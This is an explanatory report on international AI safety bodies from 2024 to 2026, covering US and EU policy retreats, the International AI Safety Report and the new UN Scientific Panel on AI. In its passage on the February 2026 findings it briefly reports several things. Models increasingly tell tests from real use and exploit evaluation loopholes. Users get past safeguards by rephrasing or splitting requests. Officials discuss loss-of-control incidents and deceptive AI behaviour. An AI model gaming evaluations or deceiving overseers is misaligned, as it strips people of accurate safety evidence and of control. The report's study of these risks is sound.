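# International AI safety bodies that persisted or grew despite national retreats, 2024 to 2026

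## National retreats from AI safety and what a buffer would have to do

In public policy, AI safety covers the technical methods, rules and guidelines that governments and companies use to limit harm from AI systems. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* applies the term to present harms, such as privacy violations and biased hiring software, and to possible later ones, such as AI-engineered pathogens. Most international work on AI safety concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models. Governments began working together on AI safety in 2023. From early 2025 several of them, above all the United States, withdrew from or weakened what they had supported, while some international bodies kept working and the United Nations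 set up two new ones.

A national retreat occurs when a government withdraws from, weakens or refuses an AI safety rule, institution or international commitment that it had earlier supported. A buffer is an international body that keeps some safety function going, or limits the damage, when a government retreats. Whether any existing body counts as a buffer depends on what governments gave up, and the record is more mixed than the speeches of 2025 suggest.

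### The high point of 2023 and 2024

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the first wave of agreements. In 2023 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, opened the Hiroshima AI Process (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). It produced the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code covers matters such as testing for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Days later the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and a second followed in Seoul in 2024. The United Kingdom had already put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their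 risks. The United States launched its own institute in November 2023, and other countries announced theirs. In autumn 2024 the United States brought the institutes together in an international network.

American officials did much of this work. The Hiroshima code drew heavily on promises that leading companies had made to the Biden White House, according to Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser whom Kraus quotes. The Biden administration also introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The new arrangements therefore depended on the US government, which would soon retreat further than any other.

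### The retreats of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. In another order that month, reproduced in CounselStack's notes to the US Code, he instructed his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

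At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Shortly afterwards, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus concedes that this may have been largely a rebranding. But the institute also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. On that evidence, the British retreat was real but fairly narrow, since it consisted of dropping topics.

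The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed more. The German Marshall Fund reports that in March 2025 NIST instructed partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read this as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In its announcement, the department complained that national security had long served as a guise for censorship and regulation, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The G7 moved the same way that month, when its leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, Kraus found, does not contain the word "safety".

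Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the American position to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, but accounts differ on the next words. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* has "and global governance of AI", while the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and its press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, both have "in global governance of AI". Neither UN text is an official record. "And" would mean that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI as such, whereas "in" would limit his objection to central control within it. The rest of the speech fits the broader reading better, since he set bureaucratic management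 against the independence of nations and called fixation on "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN debates, lists a related position of the US mission that no international body can impose centralised mandates or governance regimes that constrain AI. Taken literally, this would not affect most existing bodies, because none of those that deal with AI safety can impose anything. In practice, the US went further by declining to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, and voting against the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

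Other large states had different objections. At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's delegate attacked the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as closed formats and welcomed the UN's new panel and dialogue. France also supported the panel and dialogue. The American retreat was also selective. The US ambassador to the UN told the Senate in April 2026 that the United States would support the International Telecommunication Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization because their standards directly affect Americans (Waltz, 2026).

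Several US states continued to pass AI laws. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and New York passed a nearly identical law. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with an exemption for child protection. The German Marshall Fund notes that many legal experts expect the order to face challenges, since only Congress can override state law in this way.

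The European Union retreated by delaying the AI Act's heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in a package of changes to digital law, and the resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jack Solutions. AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation gets 12 extra months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay in its recitals to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

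The same regulation adds bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also weakens a requirement on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI and now need only take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the AI Act, is therefore a little generous in concluding that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. Still, the postponed duties apply to particular uses of AI, so the delay has limited relevance to the international bodies that deal with general-purpose models.

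Kraus doubts that the Trump administration alone explains the shift. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, about 18 months after proposing them, and by then it had a national AI company, Mistral, to protect. Lobbying by companies and competition with China pushed other governments in the same direction. An international body can act as a buffer when one member leaves by relying on the others, but these shared pressures may weaken several members' commitment at once.

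### Partial returns in 2026

The American institute, CAISI, kept testing models throughout. On 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. CAISI had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the underlying model's capabilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST gave the number but not the results, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what the testing changed.

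On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process assesses the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model in development falls into that category, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the company releases the model to those partners, on a date that may differ from the public release date. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier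 version of AI executive order* (2026). Section 3(c) bars interpreting the framework as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

Commentators disagree about how much of a return this is. Senator Mark Warner said the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year", Eastern Mirror reported. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They point out that the order assigns no evaluative purpose to the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, that it gives NIST only a consultative role, and that nobody has made clear whether the new access will feed into CAISI's testing. The benchmarking is also narrow, covering cyber capabilities but not the biological and chemical risks that CAISI examines.

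In the autumn Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the effects at NASA. On 4 October he announced a task force on the subject, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. The institute has therefore taken its third name in three years, which is the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks there include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The same office must also guard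 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The United States also stayed in the international network of institutes. The German Marshall Fund concludes from facts like this that the American retreat is partial, and advises Europeans to propose joint work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or child protection without calling it AI safety. This advice is sensible for testing, but it does less for shared political commitments or legal duties on developers, which the federal government has not returned to.

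### Four kinds of function

International bodies on AI safety do quite different work, and a retreat affects each kind of work differently.

| Function | What it produces | What it depends on | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Reviews of the evidence on capabilities and risks | Experts, published research, a secretariat | International AI Safety Report; UN Scientific Panel |
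| Political forum | Meetings, declarations, sometimes agreements | Governments that attend and sign | UN Global Dialogue; AI summits |
| Company reporting | Public accounts of how companies manage risk | Companies that choose to answer | OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code |
| Technical testing | Measurements of particular models | Access to models, skilled staff, computing power | AI safety institutes and their network |

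A secretariat is the permanent staff that organises a body's work, together with the institution that houses and pays them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, provides one for the Hiroshima code's reporting framework, a questionnaire in which companies publicly describe how they follow the code.

A body can perform one of these functions without the others. The International AI Safety Report is meant to give policymakers a common base of evidence. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that it draws on more than 100 independent experts. Its writers can review published research without a government's signature, but their mandate gives them no access to a company's unreleased model. An institute with such access may keep most of its findings from the public.

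A scientific review can lose a government's endorsement and still keep its authors, including those from that country. A political forum suffers more when a government stays away, because its value comes mostly from governments taking part. Company reporting depends on the firms, which may keep answering a questionnaire after their own government loses interest, or may take that as permission to stop. Testing is probably the hardest function to replace from abroad, because most leading frontier developers are American and a foreign institute can test their unreleased models only if the companies agree.

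### Four questions for judging a buffer

Four questions separate the ways in which a body might, or might not, make up for a national retreat:

1. Does the body keep operating without the retreating state?
2. Does it still do what it was created for?
3. Does it supply something the state stopped supplying?
4. Does it change what that state or its companies do?

Meetings, publications and budgets easily show whether a body is still operating, but judging whether it has kept its purpose requires comparing its founding mandate with its present work. The American institute, though a national body, is an example of one that kept operating while its purpose changed. It has more agreements with developers than it had in 2024 and has completed many evaluations, so counting only these would show no retreat. But its original mission was to advance the science of AI safety, and its present one combines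 security testing with promoting American technology.

Judging whether an international body fills the gap left by a state requires knowing what the state stopped doing. The US federal government ended a legal duty to report test results, withdrew its support from several shared statements, and dropped work on fairness, but it continued to test models for cyber and biological dangers. A foreign institute that runs such tests usefully adds to American work but doesn't replace anything the US government dropped. A scientific report can keep neglected risks in public view, though it cannot restore a legal duty.

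Influence is the hardest of the four to show, because it requires evidence that a government or company acted differently than it otherwise would have. One sequence of events from 2025 and 2026 is compatible with influence but is very weak evidence for it. In September 2025 Bengio warned the Security Council that AI was already facilitating cyberattacks, and just over eight months later Trump signed an order about AI and cyber capabilities. But the order mentions no international body. Its stated aims are American security and "global AI dominance", and Warner traced parts of it to Biden's 2023 order.

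Survival shows only that a body kept operating. A body can outlast a national retreat by dropping the disputed part of its work, or by meeting without deciding anything. It may even survive because it has little effect, since a government has little reason to oppose a body that places no burden on its companies. In that case, the longest-lived bodies would be among the least useful buffers.

Studying only the bodies that survived can also make voluntary arrangements look more durable than they are. None of the international bodies in the table can bind anyone, but some other voluntary arrangements lapsed. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. Kraus also lists the Biden administration's talks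 on AI with China, which brought senior officials together in Geneva, among the efforts that fizzled or lost priority in 2025. Any feature that the surviving bodies share with these failures, such as being voluntary, cannot by itself explain why they survived.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Scientific Panel in February 2026, when American opposition was already public. The panel shows that other states can create such a body over Washington's objection, but not how a body copes when a state that helped to found, fund and staff it leaves. Evidence on that has to come mostly from older organisations outside AI that a powerful member has left.

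## The International AI Safety Report

An American official sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, but the US government declined to back the second edition in February 2026. Few AI bodies have lost a major state after it joined. Britain commissioned the report and employs most of its staff, so the loss of American backing threatened it less than it might have.

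### From Bletchley to the second edition

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of the science. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared the idea to efforts on problems such as climate change, where experience suggests that a shared scientific picture is an important first step toward collective action. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, to chair the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Britain published rules for the report in February 2024. The UK government said in a press release that it had based the rules on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

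The report was initially planned only through the end of 2024. Its rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), provided for one publication in the second quarter of that year and another in the fourth, and left the secretariat to explore options for anything later. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May, in time for the Seoul summit. The full version, renamed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), slipped to January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In the foreword, Bengio describes it as the work of 96 experts.

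Nine months later Bengio and two new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with changes in the technology and its risks. They therefore added shorter "key updates". The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

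The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of that month's summit in India. It appears to be the latest, since the Australian government's *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two key updates.

### How the experts produce an edition

Bengio has unusually wide powers for the chair of an international review. Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on content, including the wording of the final version. For the 2026 edition, he had a team of 33 writers, made up of two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 others. They summarise existing research and carry out no experiments of their own. Under the rules, they may include work that has not been peer reviewed if the source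 is of high quality.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters and send the result to senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from the nominating governments and organisations. The writers, lead writers and chair consider the comments and incorporate those they think appropriate.

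The panel advises the chair but does not approve the text. It meets at least twice while a report is being produced, with the chair presiding, and the secretariat collects its comments. Members also see a near-final version. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback only (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

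A government that dislikes a sentence in the International AI Safety Report can complain, record a dissent or leave, but it can't stop publication. Governments have much more control over the IPCC's summary for policymakers. They approve it line by line, and a government can hold up approval over a sentence it dislikes.

The 2024 rules formally covered only the interim and first full reports and called for a review before any further ones. The change log on the UK government's page records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new rules. The 2026 edition describes the panel as advisory and the chair as ultimately responsible, as the 2024 rules did. However, it describes the writing team, led by the chair, as jointly having full discretion over content, which the rules had left to the chair.

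The rules also require neutrality on policy, so no edition makes policy recommendations. The rules do not give a reason, but one benefit is that governments with opposed views on regulation can nominate people to the same panel, as China, the European Union and, until 2026, the United States did. The drawback is that the report can describe how well a safeguard works but cannot advise anyone to require it. Panel members can still draw their own conclusions in public. Antonio Krüger, Germany's nominee, responded to the 2026 edition by calling for a German AI safety institute, according to DFKI, the research centre he heads.

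The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montréal where Bengio works, share the secretariat. The 2026 edition credits nine people at the British institute and five at Mila, up from eight and two in January 2025. Bengio has thanked the British government for its operational support and for agreeing that the scientists should be completely independent. Neither the 2024 rules nor the credits of the two full editions include a budget, so the exact division of costs between Britain and Mila is unclear.

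### How the United States left the panel

The panel began with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN, as the UK government noted when it published the interim report. The OECD had joined by January 2025, bringing the panel to 33 seats. By February 2026 it had 32. The table shows every seat whose holder changed. It draws on the credits of the January 2025 edition, a list dated 4 July 2025 in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, and the author list in the 2026 edition.

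| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | New nominee |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | New nominee |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Vacant | New nominee |
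| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | No seat |

The same people held the other 25 seats throughout. The 2026 author list does not match names to countries, but it includes three newcomers, Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, for the three seats marked "new nominee". Most of the turnover therefore looks like ordinary replacement, and the United States is the only country that no longer appears.

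The Trump administration also did not abandon the report as soon as it took office. Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, was on the list in July, a month after the American institute was renamed and almost six months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. In the second key update, of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries on the panel. The update doesn't name them, so it is weaker evidence than the July list, but it suggests that the United States left in the last ten weeks before publication.

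Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request to explain the decision, and the reason remains unknown. The United States may have objected to the content, or it may have wanted to avoid international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because a government that objected only to certain passages could have asked for a note of dissent. But that option comes from rules written for the first report, and nobody has said whether officials considered it.

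Nominating an expert has never meant endorsing the text, so what the United States refused was less than approval of the findings. Both full editions carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported them, and the 2024 rules include no step at which governments sign anything. A country's presence on the list shows that it nominated someone. China's listing, for example, does not show that Beijing accepts the report's findings on loss of control.

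Publicity for the report has sometimes blurred the distinction. The press release for the second key update described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The release for the February edition more precisely described an advisory panel "with nominees from" that number (PR Newswire, 2026). The figure includes 29 states and three organisations, so it does not mean that more than 30 countries took part.

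The American seat still had some practical value. According to the July 2025 list, panel members share and promote the findings in their countries. Both American nominees worked for the Commerce Department, which contains the office that tests models for the US government. Brazil, Chile and India nominated academics. When the United States left, the report lost an official contact in the department where its findings on testing might have been most useful.

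American companies and researchers at American universities kept contributing to the report, although the US government would not support it. Nine of the 2026 edition's 33 writers gave an American university as their affiliation, down from 12 of 30 in 2025. The fall may have nothing to do with the government, since the team was changing anyway. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI joined them in 2026.

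Bengio said of the refusal that efforts to understand AI benefit from the widest possible agreement among countries. The lists show that no other country followed the United States. Yi Zeng remained China's nominee, and close American partners such as Israel, Japan and the United Arab Emirates kept their seats.

### A narrower scope

The report's coverage changed at the same time as its membership. The 2025 edition had 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. The report no longer has separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration or the gap between countries in AI research and development. The main addition among the risks is a section on human autonomy, which covers matters such as whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. The part on managing risk has a new section on societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to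 absorb and recover from harm.

The report now covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the scope. Careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report would complement other assessments, including that of the UN's new Scientific Panel.

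The first reason is what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, so the report concentrates on those areas.

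A review can ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and do not know, but it cannot remove it. If tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, a government still has to decide whether a false alarm would do more harm than a missed threat. That is partly a political judgement, and a report that makes no recommendations leaves it to the government.

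The boundary around emerging risks is also less clear than the definition implies. Effects on employment stayed in, although they are as broad a social issue as market concentration. The 2026 edition cites the Bletchley Declaration, the closing statement of the 2023 summit, in support of its focus. The declaration drew attention to misuse, control and cybersecurity in frontier AI, but it also recognised fairness, accountability, privacy and human rights. The 2026 edition keeps to the first group of concerns and leaves most of the second to others.

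The British and American governments retreated from work on bias and fairness in 2025, and a year later the report dropped its section on bias, so it no longer makes up for that part of their retreats. Bengio attributes the new scope to extensive consultation, and the timing alone does not show that either government asked for the change.

The UN panel now covers some of the subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, five months after the narrower edition of the International AI Safety Report, and covers environmental implications, human rights, information and democracy, among other subjects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour therefore depends on a body that the United States opposed from the start.

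### The findings of February 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose AI had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human oversight, could reliably complete some coding jobs that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Performance was still "jagged", however, and the same systems might fail to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a simple error in a long task.

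The International AI Safety Report divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the evidence for them varied a good deal. There was solid evidence that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It remained unclear how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop a novice. The report found no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

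The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. It also described an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. These problems affect the report as well as the companies, since much of its evidence on capabilities comes from such tests.

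Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The International AI Safety Report described combining several safeguards as more promising than relying on one. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most such measures remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

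Several of these findings are now out of date. Leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the half-hour figure is far too low. The Olympiad comparison also understates AI's mathematical ability, and the estimate of at least 700 million weekly users is no longer current.

The February edition of the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission, the EU's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting on "incidents of loss of control of models". The meeting also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and how well people can monitor models. The Commission's brief notice does not describe the incidents, which may have been much less serious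 than the scenario in the report. Even so, officials were by then discussing loss of control as something that had already happened, whereas the February edition had treated it mainly as a future possibility.

The warning about tests has held up better. In July, when the UN panel released its report, Bengio spoke of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. Xinhua reports that the panel also restated the evidence dilemma in almost the same terms, warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Bengio co-chairs the panel.

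### The delay between evidence and publication

The first full edition was finished on 5 December 2024 and was already out of date when it was published in January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He advised readers to approach the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since they were written.

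The note openly acknowledged the problem but could not update the chapters themselves. The 2026 edition had a similar gap, since it appeared in early February and relied on evidence from before December 2025. Two months is quick for a text with more than 100 contributors and several rounds of review, but the underlying research is older, and some information never reaches the writers. The report notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

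The key updates helped with a different delay, the wait between editions, but did so unevenly. The first update came more than eight months after the first full report. The second followed six weeks later, and the next full edition ten weeks after that. If the Australian government's count was still accurate on 1 June 2026, another long gap had begun, as no update had appeared in the four months after the second edition.

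Updates also work only if they keep enough of the review that gives the report its authority, which is easier because they are shorter and cover one subject at a time. The 2026 edition also includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Governments can use the scenarios to prepare for several possible futures. Scenarios do not date as quickly as test scores, but they are no substitute for reporting an incident soon after it happens.

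### Dependence on Britain and on one chair

The American refusal did little harm, partly because the United States supplied little that others would have had to replace. Britain, by contrast, commissioned the report and provides nine of the 14 people in the secretariat. Its science and technology department issues the report in its own research series, and the Crown owns the text. A British minister has written a foreword to each full edition, alongside a minister from the country hosting the next summit.

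Britain has also partly retreated since the first edition. Yet the AI Security Institute's part of the secretariat grew by one person between the two editions, and the British minister promised continued support for international partnerships in the 2026 foreword. The change in British policy has so far not weakened the report's staffing. This reflects Britain's priorities, but it does not show that the report could continue without British support.

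If the British government withdrew, the existing editions would remain available, because their open licence allows others to republish them. The next edition would be harder to save, because the secretariat recruits writers, works with governments on nominations, convenes the panel and coordinates changes to the text. Mila has supplied a larger share of the staff since 2025 and could be the starting point for a replacement, particularly if Canada or another government paid for more staff. But Mila would have to take over the relations Britain has built since Bletchley with the 28 other governments on the panel, and there is no public plan for this.

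The chair's authority has helped protect the report from government pressure. No state could make Bengio remove a finding by threatening to withhold its support, and he could publish without the United States. But this arrangement also gives one person a lot of control over the report. Bengio has chaired every edition and has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Readers who reject that view may suspect that it influenced the choice of "emerging risks", since he has the final say on scope.

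There are some safeguards against this. The contributors openly disagree on important questions, the rules require editions to present expert disagreement objectively, and many outside reviewers see the drafts. The lead writers under Bengio have also changed, with Clare and Prunkl replacing Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led the writing of the first full edition and later became advisers. But the series has not yet had to replace its chair, and the 2024 rules set no term for the post and no procedure for choosing a successor. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, so his illness or resignation, or a loss of trust in him, would affect both of the main international reviews of AI.

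## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN's Scientific Panel has 40 experts who review existing research and publish their findings, much like the International AI Safety Report. Its political base is different because the General Assembly created the panel by resolution and appointed its members by vote. The United States opposed those appointments in February 2026 and lost by 117 votes to 2. The panel published its first report less than five months later.

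### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a temporary expert group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, to study international cooperation on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Governments accepted both ideas in September 2024, while Joe Biden was still the American president, as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact left most of the panel's design to later negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led in New York.

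Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited say in how the panel ran itself and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any means for governments to influence it. There was wide agreement, however, on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

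The table traces the two disputed points through the 2025 drafts. It draws on CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and the later texts themselves. CADE is a civil society project on digital policy that followed the talks.

| Text | Who would choose the members | Regular link to governments |
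|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | The elected advisers contribute to the experts' reports |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members, and states nominate half of the committee | A new "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year to discuss the panel's work |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | One discussion in the General Assembly each year |
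| Resolution, 26 August | As in the second revision | Up to two discussions in the General Assembly each year |

The result was closer to what the richer countries wanted. The General Assembly can question the co-chairs, but governments cannot approve or amend the panel's findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, but governments did not get this milder power either.

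The drawback was that selection ran entirely through the UN. A revision dropped the appointment committee, which Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, had considered an important improvement. The group called the revision "a clear regression". The revision, one of several published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but did not require it.

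The United Nations draft of 24 June made disclosure compulsory, barred UN employees from serving, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The United Nations draft of 17 July replaced the nationality limit with one on affiliation, which would have allowed any number of members from one country as long as their affiliations differed. It also removed a reference to nominations from member states. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and again gives "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate.

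The plans for a political agreement became weaker as the rules for the scientists became stricter. The June text provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In July the drafters replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, governments will only hold consultations in 2027 to agree on "common understandings". This probably made it easier for governments that feared UN regulation to accept the scientific panel.

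On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/325, and the UN General Assembly record shows that it did so without a vote. Any member state could have requested one, including the United States, then seven months into Donald Trump's second term. Letting a text pass is weaker than supporting it, but the United States had not tried to stop the panel at either of two earlier stages, one under Joe Biden and one under Trump, before it objected in February 2026.

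### Members, staff and money

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Under the resolution, he had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. The 19 women and 21 men on the list come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

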